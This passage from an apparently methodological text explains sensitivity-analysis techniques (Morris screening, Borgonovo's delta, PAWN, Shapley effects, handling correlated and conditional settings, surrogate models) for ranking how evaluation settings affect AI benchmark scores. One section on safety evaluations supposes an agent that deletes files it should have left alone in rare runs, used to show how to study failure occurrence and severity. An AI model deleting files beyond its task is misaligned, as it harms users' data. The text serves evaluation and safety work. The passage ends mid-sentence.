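The paths are also independent of each other, so one crashed simulation does not ruin the whole design. The Pulse study excludes a pair of neighbouring runs if either run has an error flag. An evaluator could do the same for crashes unrelated to the settings, such as those caused by a network outage, but it would be a mistake to exclude crashes that a setting causes. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, tight memory limits made some runs crash, and discarding those runs would have removed part of the effect the engineers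 wanted to measure.

### Averaging the effects

Morris summarised the effects of each setting by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains how to read them. If all the effects of a setting are zero, the setting is negligible. If they all have the same nonzero value, the setting acts linearly and independently of the others. If they vary, either the response to the setting is curved or the setting interacts with another one, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

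In the four-score example from the previous section, each setting has only two values, so a step switches from one to the other and Δ is 1. Switching from prompt A to prompt B adds 2 points without tools (60 to 62) and 14 points with tools (64 to 78), a mean of 8. Turning the tools on adds 4 points under prompt A and 16 under prompt B, a mean of 10. The tools rank above the prompt, as they did with the Sobol indices. A setting with two values cannot have a curved response, so without noise, any difference between its two effects must come from an interaction. The standard deviation is 6 points for both settings because they share that interaction.

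The mean effect of a setting, μ, can understate its importance because positive and negative effects cancel. In the token-budget example, the step-by-step prompt lowered the score by 2 points with the small budget and raised it by 14 with the large one. The mean effect is 6, but the average size of the change is 8. If the changes had been −10 and +10, the mean would have been zero. Campolongo and colleagues therefore proposed μ*, the mean of the absolute effects. The evaluator can calculate both measures from the same runs. When μ and μ* are equal in size, the setting always moves the score in the same direction. When μ is near zero and μ* is large, the direction depends on the other settings.

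They compared both means with total indices on test functions. For a function with 12 inputs, positive and negative effects cancelled, leaving most inputs with a plain mean of about zero, whereas μ* from 130 runs followed the total indices well. For another with 20 inputs, μ* from 210 runs was roughly proportional to total indices computed from 21,504 runs.

Those functions had no noise, and noise affects μ* more than μ. Suppose a setting has no effect and the score of each run has a standard deviation of 3 points, as it could on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points and an average absolute size of 3.4 points. If Δ is 1, then as the evaluator adds paths, μ tends to zero but μ* tends to 3.4. The evaluator can estimate this noise floor by running some configurations twice and averaging the absolute differences. A setting whose μ* is close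 to the floor may have no effect.

### Why the result is a ranking

The values of μ* are in score points, and they do not add up to the variance or to any other fixed total. Campolongo and colleagues give an example with nine inputs in three groups, which had μ* values of 7.9, 1.1 and 0.7 and total indices of 0.995, 0.010 and 0.001. Treating the μ* values as shares would attribute 11% of the variance to the second group, whose total index is only 1%.

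This is because the total index is based on variance, which depends on squared effects. For a setting with two equally likely values, the variance in the total index is a quarter of the mean squared effect. The prompt's effects of 2 and 14 give (4 + 196)/2 ÷ 4 = 25, and the tools' effects of 4 and 16 give 34, as in the previous section. μ* averages absolute effects, so it gives less weight to rare large ones. Suppose one setting moves the score by 20 points on one path in ten and has no effect on the others, while a second moves it by 2 points on every path. Both have a μ* of 2, but the mean squared effect is 40 for the first and 4 for the second, so the first has a total index ten times larger.

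Reading σ alongside μ* helps catch such cases. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) combines them into one score, the square root of μ*² + σ². The score is about 6.3 for the occasional effect and 2 for the steady one. Even so, a screening with ten paths will miss a one-in-ten effect about a third of the time.

Screening works best as a first stage. Campolongo and colleagues applied it to an atmospheric chemistry model with 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs. Each run took one to five minutes. Ten paths required 570 runs, while a two-matrix design with 1,000 rows would have required 58,000, or at least 40 days of computing on one machine. Rain intensity ranked first or second for every output. To check the bottom of the ranking, the researchers ran a variance-based analysis on two groups, the 14 least influential inputs and the other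 42. The 14 inputs together accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each output. An evaluator could test a list of apparently harmless settings together in the same way before holding them constant. Machine-learning researchers have also used Morris screening on hyperparameters.

Morris screening can also be applied to groups of settings. The evaluator changes all the settings in a group at once and records the absolute change in the score. With 40 minor formatting and software options sorted into eight groups, ten paths take 90 runs instead of 410. However, this doesn't measure the effects of individual options, and two options in the same group can offset each other on a given path. Group rankings can also be wrong when the groups are similarly important. In another of the nine-input tests, the total indices were 0.436, 0.393 and 0.429, but μ* ranked the second group above the third.

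### What a step means for a judge or a prompt

Elementary effects assume that a setting has an order and a scale. An evaluator with four judges could number them 1 to 4 and enter the numbers into standard software, but with Δ equal to 2/3, every step moves two places along the list. The design would therefore compare only judge 1 with judge 3 and judge 2 with judge 4. If judges 1 and 3 are equally lenient and judges 2 and 4 are equally strict, every elementary effect for the choice of judge is zero, even though that choice changes the score. Numbering the same judges differently could produce nonzero effects.

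It is safer to define a step as a switch to another randomly chosen category, and not to divide by Δ. Then μ* is the average absolute change in the score when one judge replaces another. The plain mean is useful only if the evaluator fixes a direction, such as from no tools to tools, because the score change from judge 1 to judge 2 has the opposite sign to the change from judge 2 to judge 1. For a fair comparison with numerical settings, the evaluator should also use raw score changes for the numerical settings, with a step large enough to represent a realistic change.

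As with the Sobol indices, the ranking depends on which categories are listed. If the listed prompt templates are nearly identical, the template will seem unimportant.

*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes another way to handle a mix of numerical and categorical settings. The analyst divides a sample of the numerical settings into slices, pairs each slice with one combination of categories, and fits a statistical model to all the results. This approach suits evaluations with few categories, since four judges, four templates and four scaffolds would already require 64 slices.

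### Borgonovo's delta

Any single statistic discards information about the scores. Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, points out that variance is enough to describe a decision-maker's uncertainty in two cases, when the output is normally distributed or when the decision-maker's utility is quadratic. Someone who needs a model to pass a threshold, or to avoid a particular kind of failure, does not have quadratic utility.

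His alternative, delta, compares two probability densities, curves in which the area over any range of scores is the probability of a score in that range. Let p(y) be the density of the score when all settings vary, and p(y | Xᵢ) the density when setting i has a known value. Then

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

The integral is the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages this area over the possible values of setting i. Each curve encloses an area of 1, so the area between them is at most 2, and the factor of ½ puts delta on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score does not depend on the setting, the two curves coincide and delta is zero. Analysts call such measures moment-independent because they do not rely on the mean, the variance or any other single moment of the distribution.

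A benchmark score has a limited number of possible values, so it has no density. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) covers this case by defining delta with the total variation distance. For a list of possible scores, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each score's probabilities under the two distributions being compared.

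A hypothetical evaluation shows what delta adds. The score is always 70 at low temperature and either 60 or 80, with equal probability, at high temperature. The evaluator weights the two temperatures equally.

| Score | All runs | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The mean score is 70 at both temperatures, so temperature has a first-order index of zero. But a customer who needs consistent results would want to know that temperature changes the spread of scores. For low temperature, the absolute differences from the column for all runs are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and half their sum is 0.5. The same calculation for high temperature also gives 0.5, so delta is 0.5.

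The total index can also detect the effect if the random seed is treated as a setting. Suppose one seed gives 60 at high temperature and another gives 80. With either seed fixed, changing the temperature moves the score between 70 and either 60 or 80, which gives a variance of 25. The variance over all runs is 50, so temperature's total index is 0.5. If the evaluator cannot control the seed, the whole spread is part of the replicate noise ε. The function f is then 70 at both temperatures, so it has no variance to decompose. Delta can be estimated without controlling the seed, given enough runs at each temperature to estimate the two distributions.

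Borgonovo found a similar pattern on a standard test function of three inputs. The third input had a first-order index of 0.02 but a delta of 0.28. The first input ranked highest on both Sobol indices, while the second input ranked highest on delta. In a seven-parameter risk assessment model, the same four parameters ranked lowest on both delta and the total index, but a different parameter ranked highest on each. For that model, an analyst could have used either measure to decide which parameters to ignore.

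Unlike variance shares, the deltas of individual settings need not add up to a fixed total. For a deterministic model with a continuous output, the joint delta of all inputs is 1. It is lower when the output is noisy or can take only a few values. In the temperature example, the joint delta of temperature and seed is 0.625.

### The PAWN index

Estimating a density from a finite number of runs requires smoothing the scores or grouping them into bins, and those choices affect the result. Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener avoided this in 2015 by comparing cumulative distributions instead. The cumulative distribution F(y) is the probability of a score of y or less, which an analyst can estimate as the fraction of runs that score y or less.

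For a given value of setting i, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

KS(xᵢ) = max over y of |F(y) − F(y | xᵢ)|

The PAWN index is the mean, median or maximum of these distances over all values of the setting. In the temperature example, the cumulative probabilities at 60, 70 and 80 are 0.25, 0.75 and 1 for all runs, 0, 1 and 1 at low temperature, and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 at high temperature. The largest gap is 0.25 in both comparisons, so the PAWN index is 0.25 whichever summary the analyst uses. This is half of delta because fixing the temperature low removes both the 60s and the 80s, and total variation counts both changes while the largest gap between the curves counts only one.

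An analyst can restrict the PAWN index to part of the output range, such as extreme values, according to the web page of the SAFE Toolbox software package, which includes PAWN. Mutual information and HSIC also use more than the variance of the score. Mutual information measures how much knowing a setting reduces the entropy of the score, and HSIC is a kernel measure of dependence.

These measures originally required many runs. Borgonovo's algorithm runs a full sample at each of many fixed values of every setting, which takes as many runs as estimating first-order indices directly from their definition. Newer estimators work from one ordinary sample. In *Distribution-based sensitivity analysis from a generic input-output sample*, Pianosi and Wagener removed PAWN's need for a special sampling design by splitting the range of a setting into intervals and comparing the scores within each interval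 with those of the whole sample. *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2020) also uses cumulative distributions to estimate sensitivity measures for outputs that span orders of magnitude, as the cost of an agent's runs can.

The distribution of a small group of scores differs by chance from that of the full sample, so even an irrelevant setting gets an estimate above zero. An evaluator can gauge this bias by assigning random labels to the runs and calculating the index for those labels. PAWN estimates also depend on the number of intervals and the summary statistic, and researchers have tested how stable they are under different choices.

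### When a threshold makes the rankings disagree

Chen and Li (2024), in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, compared these measures on a model of Australian eucalypt fires. It predicts how fast a fire spreads from wind speed, humidity, air temperature and the age of the fuel. Below 5 km/h, wind has no effect. Above that speed, an extra term makes the fire spread faster. When the average wind speed was well away from the threshold, all the methods produced the same ranking. When it was 4.7 km/h, with a standard deviation of 0.5, they disagreed:

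| Input | Total index | Delta | PAWN (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Humidity | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Air temperature | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Fuel age | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

About a quarter of the simulated winds exceeded the threshold, and they produced a long tail of fast fires that accounted for most of the variance. The variance was 246 with all inputs varying and about 20 with the wind fixed at its average. Humidity changed the speed of ordinary fires as well, so it influenced the bulk of the distribution more than wind did. It also ranked first by mutual information.

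Part of the disagreement may come from estimation. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between two distributions cannot exceed their total variation distance, so the mean PAWN index cannot exceed delta if both average over the same input values. In the table, the mean PAWN index is larger than delta for three of the four inputs. Either the two calculations weighted the input values differently or at least one of them contains a substantial error. The contrast between delta and PAWN is therefore weaker evidence than the contrast between variance and mutual information.

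Chen and Li suggest that variance-based methods may be unsuitable near such a threshold because they attribute nearly all the uncertainty to the wind. Whether they are unsuitable depends on the purpose. Someone planning an evacuation cares most about fast fires, and in this model wind causes that tail of the distribution. An AI evaluation could have a similar threshold if the token budget is close to the response length the model needs. Slightly smaller budgets would cut off many answers, so the budget would dominate the variance even if the prompt had more influence on the runs that finished.

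### Rare failures in safety evaluations

A safety evaluation might test whether an agent deletes files it should have left alone. If this happens in one run in 200, the average score gives the evaluator little of the information they need. Measures that use the whole distribution can also be close to zero for an input that affects rare failures. Suppose the evaluator uses two scaffolds equally often, and the agent never fails with the first but fails in 1% of runs with the second. If the output is whether the run failed, the scaffold's delta and PAWN index are both 0.005, because the distributions differ in so few runs.

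Derennes and colleagues use an index that measures the total variation distance between a setting's distribution over all runs and its distribution over the failed runs. Here, the second scaffold accounts for half of all runs and every failure, so the distance is 0.5, the maximum for a setting with two equally likely values.

The input that causes a failure can differ from the input that determines its severity. In one toy model, two independent inputs have means of zero, and their variances are 1 for X₁ and 5 for X₂. The output is X₁ when X₁ is 3 or less, and X₁ + |X₂| otherwise. A failure is an output above 3. Only X₁ determines whether the system fails, so its index for the occurrence of failure is 0.9987 and that of X₂ is zero. Among the failures, however, delta is 0.08 for X₁ and 0.77 for X₂, so X₂ has more influence on severity. In an agent evaluation, the prompt might determine whether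 the agent starts deleting files, while its access permissions determine how many it deletes. An evaluator who studied only the occurrence of failures or only their severity could recommend the wrong safeguard.

Both analyses need failed runs, and at a failure rate of one in 200, an evaluator can expect only five in a thousand runs. Derennes and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to generate more. The algorithm keeps the runs closest to failure, copies their inputs, changes the copies slightly and accepts only changes that keep the output above the current cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats these steps until it reaches the failure region. Pass or fail results don't show which runs came closer to failure, so the evaluator would need a graded measure, such as a judge's rating of how close the agent came to causing harm. The method also assumes a deterministic model, and a noisy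 judge could make a harmless configuration look dangerous.

### Correlated settings

The formula for Borgonovo's delta requires a joint distribution of the settings, but the settings don't have to be independent. *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (Corno, Georg and colleagues, 2019) used delta alongside Sobol indices because Sobol indices do not extend easily to correlated inputs. The manufacturers of these accelerator cavities had sorted the components by frequency before welding them together, so the properties of neighbouring components were related.

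Delta still does not distinguish an input that affects the score from one that is only correlated with it. Suppose tools raise a score from 61 to 71 and the prompt has no effect, but developers always use prompt A without tools and prompt B with them. Half of the scores are 61 and half are 71. The prompt predicts the score as well as the tool setting does, so both have a delta of 0.5. If the evaluator varied the two independently, the prompt's delta would fall to zero. Derennes and colleagues acknowledge that results for correlated inputs can be hard to interpret, and suggest combining delta with Shapley effects, which divide the credit among the inputs.

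## When settings are correlated or cannot be combined

Sobol indices divide the variance cleanly only if the evaluator draws each setting independently of the others, which evaluators rarely do. An agent that searches the web and runs code needs many tokens, so evaluators who use an agent scaffold usually allow a large token budget. A prompt that asks the model to check its answer with code makes sense only if the model can run code. The number of results per web search is undefined when search is off.

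These examples involve three different problems. The scaffold and the token budget are correlated. Every combination is possible, but some are much more common than others. The code-checking prompt without a code tool is an impossible combination, or at least one nobody would use. The number of search results is a conditional setting, which exists only when another setting has a certain value.

### The four scores with correlated settings

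Suppose the scores in the four-score example stay the same, but evaluators now usually give the model tools with prompt B and withhold them with prompt A.

| Configuration | Score | Probability if independent | Probability if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, tools off | 60 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Prompt B, tools off | 62 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Prompt A, tools on | 64 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Prompt B, tools on | 78 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

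Each prompt still appears in half of the runs, and so do the tools. Only the pairing has changed, which gives the two settings a correlation of 0.6. The variance rises from 50 to 70.76 because the lowest and highest scores now make up 80% of the runs.

Runs with prompt A average 60.8 and runs with prompt B average 74.8. The gap has grown from 8 points to 14 because most runs with prompt B now also have tools. The variance between the two averages is 49, so the prompt's first-order index is 49/70.76 = 0.69. The same calculation for the tools gives 54.76/70.76 = 0.77. The two indices add up to 1.47 because each includes the variance that the prompt and the tools share. Each index still correctly measures how well its setting predicts the score. Learning which prompt a run used would reduce the variance by 69% on average, partly because the prompt helps predict whether the model had tools.

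The total indices fall instead. With the tools setting fixed, 80% of the remaining runs use the same prompt, so the prompt varies less than before. The average remaining variance is 16, which gives the prompt a total index of 0.23. The total index for the tools is 21.76/70.76 = 0.31. With independent settings, a total index can never be smaller than the first-order index, so if a setting's true total index is smaller than its true first-order index, the settings must be correlated.

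Correlation can also hide effects. If evaluators usually provided tools with prompt A and withheld them with prompt B, the first-order indices would be only 0.04 and 0.30. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) makes the general point that analysts can still estimate Sobol indices for dependent inputs, but can't read them as percentages of the variance.

### Why the variances no longer add up

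The earlier decomposition worked because the average product of any two terms was zero. Here the usual formulas give a prompt effect of ±7 and a tools effect of ±7.4, and the average of their product is 7 × 7.4 × 0.6 = 31.08. If the analyst defines the interaction as the remainder of each score, the variances of the three terms add up to 132.92, almost twice the variance of the scores. If the analyst instead defines the interaction's share as the remainder of the variance, that share is 1 − 0.69 − 0.77, or about −0.47.

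Mathematicians have repaired the decomposition by relaxing its requirements. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) traces this approach to Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007. An interaction term must still be uncorrelated with the effects of the settings it contains, but the effects of different settings may be correlated with each other. For the four scores, this rule gives ±4 for the prompt and ±5 for the tools, the same effects as in the independent case. The interaction is +1.2 in the two common configurations and −4.8 in the two rare ones. The variance is then

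70.76 = 16 + 25 + 5.76 + 2 × 12

where 12 is the covariance between the prompt effect and the tools effect. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, call a term's own variance its structural contribution and its covariance with other terms its correlative contribution. Adding the two gives 28 for the prompt and 37 for the tools, or 40% and 52% of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the other 8%.

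These shares add up to one, but they can be negative. If the prompt's effect were ±4, the other effect were ±8, and the correlation were −0.6, the prompt would contribute 16 − 19.2 = −3.2 to the variance. An evaluator would struggle to explain a negative share of the variance to a customer.

The decomposition is also less firmly determined than the original. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that it is unique if no group of settings completely determines another and if a matrix of the strongest correlations between groups is positive definite, which rules out perfect correlation. But they point out that a different rule about which terms must be uncorrelated could give a different decomposition. Two analysts with the same scores and probabilities could therefore report different shares without either making a mistake.

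### Shapley effects

When settings are correlated, the variance that a setting explains depends on what the analyst already knows. If the analyst learns the prompt first, the prompt explains 49 of the 70.76, and the tools setting explains the remaining 21.76. If the analyst learns the tools setting first, it explains 54.76 and leaves 16 for the prompt. The prompt's first-order index is its share when it comes first, and its total index is its share when it comes last.

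Some researchers report both figures, and Iooss and Prieur (2017) review this work in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. Kucherenko and colleagues estimate first-order and total indices by drawing some inputs from their distribution given the others. Mara, Tarantola and Annoni calculate four indices for each input. The "full" first-order and total indices include what the input shares with others through correlation, and the "independent" ones exclude it. To get them, the analyst rewrites the correlated inputs in terms of independent random numbers, then does an ordinary Sobol analysis of those numbers. In the four-score example, one random number could choose the prompt and another could give the tools setting an 80% chance of following the usual pairing. The method requires a separate ordering for each input, which Iooss and Prieur call cumbersome. The theory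 also assumes continuous inputs, whereas prompts and judges are categories.

In 2014 Art Owen proposed combining the orders into one number per input. He borrowed a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley had devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a group of settings u, let c(u) be the share of the variance that the group explains:

c(u) = Var(E[Y | Xᵤ]) / Var(Y)

The Shapley effect of setting i is the average increase in c from adding setting i to the settings before it, over all possible orders. In the example, the prompt's effect is 0.46, the average of 0.69 and 0.23, and the tools' effect is 0.54, the average of 0.77 and 0.31. Shapley effects are never negative, because learning another setting cannot reduce the variance explained. Without replicate noise, they add up to one.

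If the settings were independent, the Shapley effects would be 0.41 and 0.59, since each setting gets its first-order index plus half of the interaction. Correlation has brought the two effects closer together. If the correlation were perfect, the effects would be equal, because nobody could distinguish the prompt's contribution from the tools'.

With two settings, a Shapley effect is always halfway between the first-order and total indices, but this does not hold for more settings. Iooss and Prieur give the example of X₁ + X₂X₃, with X₁ and X₃ correlated. In the case they plot, the Shapley effect of X₃ is larger than both of its Sobol indices when the correlation, positive or negative, has a magnitude between about 0.65 and 0.77. An evaluator therefore can't use the two Sobol indices as limits on the Shapley effect.

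Estimating Shapley effects takes many runs. Seven settings have 5,040 possible orders and 126 groups for which the evaluator must estimate c. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) describes a method that takes two runs per draw for each group. With 1,000 draws per group, this takes 252,000 runs, compared with 9,000 for the two-matrix design. Song and colleagues reduced the work for large numbers of inputs by sampling the orders at random. Even so, Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 evaluations of a test function with three inputs. They recommend replacing a computationally demanding model with a surrogate.

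Another method uses only existing runs. The evaluator finds runs with similar values of some settings and compares their scores as if those settings had been held fixed. Numerical settings have a natural measure of similarity, but for judges or templates the evaluator would need enough runs that share exactly the same one.

Unless they rely on existing runs, these methods also require the evaluator to state how often each combination of settings occurs. Evaluators may know roughly how common each judge or template is, but they are unlikely to know the frequency of every combination.

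### Credit for a setting that does nothing

Like Borgonovo's delta, Shapley effects can give credit to a setting that has no influence on the score. In the earlier example, tools raise the score from 61 to 71, the prompt does nothing, and the two are perfectly correlated. If their correlation were 0.6 instead, the prompt would explain 36% of the variance when it is considered first, because it helps predict whether the model had tools, and none when it is considered last. Its Shapley effect would be the average of these, 0.18, even though standardising the prompt would not change any score.

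Iooss and Prieur derived the general formula for two normally distributed inputs. If the output equals X₁ and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is ρ, the Shapley effect of X₂ is ρ²/2. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022). They accept that giving an input credit through correlation can help people decide which inputs to investigate. If a leaderboard lists prompts but not tools, readers learn something about the scores from the prompts. But the credit misleads someone who wants to know what would happen if they changed the prompt.

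The two papers also disagree about whether Shapley effects can identify settings that are safe to fix. Iooss and Prieur argue that they can, because an effect near zero means that an input contributes neither by itself nor through interactions or correlations. Herin and colleagues reply that a useless input can still have a large Shapley effect. Both points are correct, so a setting with a small Shapley effect is probably safe to fix, but one with a large effect may be safe to fix too. What counts as small depends on the number of settings. With k settings, each comes last in one of every k orderings, so its total index can be up to k times its Shapley effect. If there are seven settings and one has a Shapley effect of 0.01, its total index could be as high as 0.07.

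The simplest safeguard is to also report the total index, which is zero for the useless prompt. Herin and colleagues propose an alternative to Shapley effects, called proportional marginal effects, that gives zero to any setting the score does not depend on, such as the useless prompt, however strongly that setting correlates with the others. Like Shapley effects, proportional marginal effects average over orders, but they give the orders unequal weights that depend on the total indices of groups of settings. With two settings, each setting's effect is its total index divided by the sum of the two total indices. The method requires the same runs as Shapley effects, so an evaluator can calculate both.

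For the original four scores, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Prompt, independent | Tools, independent | Prompt, correlated | Tools, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Total index | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Structural plus correlative share | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Shapley effect | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

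The proportional marginal effects don't change here because the correlation reduces both total variances by the same factor. They can change in other cases, but Herin and colleagues found them less sensitive to correlation than Shapley effects in their examples. On a model of a robot arm with eight correlated inputs, both methods ranked the length of the first segment highest, with a share of 35% by Shapley effects and 48% by proportional marginal effects, but they ranked different inputs second. Herin and colleagues describe their testing as quite limited. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), a study of radiation doses from CT scans, recommends using the two methods together. More data would not show which is right, because they follow different rules for dividing the variance that settings share.

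### Combinations that cannot occur

Now suppose prompt B tells the model to call a particular tool, so it makes sense only with tools. Three scores remain: 60 for prompt A without tools, 64 for prompt A with tools and 78 for prompt B with tools. A tools effect of 4 points and a prompt effect of 14 fit all three scores exactly. But prompt B might add 14 points with or without tools, or it might help only with tools. Distinguishing these explanations would require a meaningful score for prompt B without tools, which cannot be obtained.

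If prompt A also had to be run without tools, only the scores 60 and 78 would remain. The prompt would then completely determine the tools setting, which violates the first condition of Il Idrissi and colleagues. The evaluator would know that the two setups differ by 18 points, but could not divide those points between the prompt and the tools.

*Sensitivity Analysis on the Sphere and a Spherical ANOVA Decomposition* (2025) deals with inputs that are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, so changing one coordinate forces at least one other to change. According to the paper, if the terms of a decomposition overlap, variance can shift arbitrarily between them and make the indices unstable. An experiment that always switches on the same number of prompt parts has a similar constraint, because adding one part means removing another.

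Grouping is often the simplest remedy. The evaluator replaces the prompt and the tools with a single setting called "setup", which has three values, one for each possible configuration. If the evaluator can vary the judge and the temperature independently of the setup, ordinary Sobol indices are valid for all three. Grouping also reduces the number of runs the two-matrix design needs, since that number depends on the number of groups. Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory because analysts may need the indices of individual inputs, and an index for the setup indeed does not distinguish the prompt from the tools. But when some combinations cannot occur, the scores may not contain the information needed to separate the two.

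Grouping also works for settings that are merely correlated, as long as the groups are independent of each other. If a setting is independent of a correlated group and doesn't interact with it, the setting's first-order index, total index and Shapley effect are all equal. So if the choice of judge meets these conditions, an evaluator can interpret the judge's index in the usual way, even if the effects of the prompt and the tools are hard to separate.

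### Settings that exist only when another is switched on

A conditional setting creates a different problem. Suppose half of the runs have no web search and score 60. In the other half, the model receives either 5 or 20 results per search, equally often, and scores 70 or 74. The variance of the scores is 38. Switching search on accounts for 36 of this, and the number of results accounts for the other 2, or about 5%. If an analyst treats "no results" as a third value of the number of results, that setting seems to explain all 38, because the variance between the averages for the three values includes the effect of switching search on.

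*Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) identifies this error in PED-ANOVA, an existing method that ranks hyperparameters by how much they matter for reaching the best results. The analyst compares a wide set of runs, such as the best half or all of them, with a narrower set, such as the best tenth. If a hyperparameter's values are distributed differently in the two sets, it helps determine which runs reach the narrower one. The paper proves that for a conditional hyperparameter, this measure also includes the effect of the switch that activates it.

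Their correction divides the runs into regimes, such as search off and search on, and counts only differences within each regime:

v = (γ′/γ)² Σᵢ (αᵢ²/βᵢ) D(p′ᵢ, pᵢ)

Here γ and γ′ are the fractions of runs in the wide and narrow sets, and βᵢ and αᵢ are the shares of those sets that belong to regime i. D is the Pearson divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the hyperparameter's values differs between the two sets. A regime in which the hyperparameter is inactive adds nothing. A hyperparameter's importance is its v divided by the sum of v over all hyperparameters. The same formula covers a hyperparameter whose range depends on another hyperparameter, as when one agent scaffold allows much larger token budgets than another.

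One test of the method used an artificial problem in which lower results are better. A switch selects either x, which lies between −5 and −2, or y, which lies between 2 and 5. Every run in the best half therefore uses x, and changing y cannot improve those runs. From 1,000 random runs, the new method correctly gave y almost no importance for reaching the best tenth. Two common shortcuts failed, and neither identified the importance of the switch. When runs with an inactive hyperparameter were dropped, PED-ANOVA rated x and y almost equally. Filling in the missing values with the middle of the range made its ratings unstable for less demanding targets.

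The evidence from real machine-learning problems is weaker. On six tasks, a switch selected one of six learning algorithms, each with its own hyperparameters. The authors compared the best accuracy of each algorithm with the importance of its top hyperparameter. The average correlation was 0.77 for the new method, 0.64 for PED-ANOVA with filled-in values and 0.19 or less for the other alternatives. But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a better method, because an algorithm could be accurate whatever its hyperparameters, and a low importance would then be correct. The new method's lead over PED-ANOVA with filled-in values is also fairly small.

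An evaluator could apply the method to existing runs, but its results are not shares of the variance in scores. Like a first-order index, it can miss a setting that affects scores only in combination with others. Standard software may also leave out conditional settings, so evaluators who use it would need to check how it treats them. Baba and colleagues report that the tuning library Optuna excludes them from its importance rankings by default.

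### Choosing an independent design

Analysts of the accelerator cavities had to accept the correlations the manufacturers had created, but an evaluator often has more freedom. If developers usually combine prompt B with tools, the evaluator can still run prompt B without them and give all four combinations of prompt and tool access equal weight. The ordinary indices then apply, and any difference in average scores between the prompts is an effect of the prompts. This design suits a developer deciding which setting to change.

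The independent design gives the wrong variance for someone who wants to know how much published scores vary. In the correlated example, the variance of published scores is 70.76, but the independent design gives 50 because it puts half its weight on two configurations that make up only a fifth of actual use. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend their decomposition with covariances when the dependence is inherent to what the analyst is studying, as it is here.

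An independent design can also mislead if it includes combinations that are possible but that no one would use. Suppose prompt B without tools scores 20 instead of 62 because the model keeps calling a tool that isn't available. With equal weights, the variance rises from 50 to about 465. Prompt B now averages 49 and prompt A averages 62, so prompt B looks worse, even though it scores 14 points higher with tools, the only condition in which anyone would use it. The evaluator should exclude such a configuration or group the settings.

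An evaluator who can run every sensible combination can answer both questions. Both sets of indices in this section come from the same four scores, weighted differently. Equal weights measure the effects of the settings, and weights that match actual use measure the variation that readers of published scores will encounter. If scores vary between repeated runs, the evaluator should repeat the most common configurations more often, because errors in their averages have the most influence on the analysis weighted by use. Someone working only from published results can also change the weights, but cannot add a combination that nobody has run.

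## Surrogate models that stand in for expensive runs

An evaluator who cannot complete 9,000 runs may still be able to complete a hundred and fit a surrogate model to them. A surrogate model is an approximation that predicts the score of an untested configuration almost instantly, so the evaluator can apply the two-matrix design to 9,000 predictions instead of actual runs.

Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, explain the procedure:

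1. Choose configurations that cover the space of settings evenly.
2. Run the evaluation at each of them.
3. Fit the surrogate to the scores.
4. Compare its predictions with the scores of runs that played no part in the fitting.
5. If the two agree well enough, calculate the sensitivity indices from the surrogate.

A common choice for step 1 is a Latin hypercube. For 70 runs, the evaluator divides the range of each numerical setting into 70 equal intervals and places one run in each interval. *A Framework for Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy in Gaussian Process Emulation* (Haaland, Wang and Maheshwari, 2014) recommends that every possible configuration be close to a tested one and that no two tested ones be very close together. It also recommends more runs where the output changes quickly.

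The usual measure of agreement in step 4 is

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the score of a held-out run, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean held-out score. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. The runs used for fitting cannot serve as the test, because a flexible surrogate can match them exactly and still predict new runs badly. An evaluator with few runs can leave out one at a time, refit the surrogate to the rest and predict the missing score.

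### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function f as a random draw from a family of functions. The covariance function describes this family by specifying how similar the scores of two configurations are likely to be. A popular choice is the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2θ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between configurations x and x′, σ² is the variance of f around its mean, and θ is the length scale. Nearby configurations have similar scores, and the similarity fades over a distance of about θ. Each setting usually has its own length scale.

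If μ is the overall mean and y the list of observed scores, the predicted mean and variance at a new configuration x are

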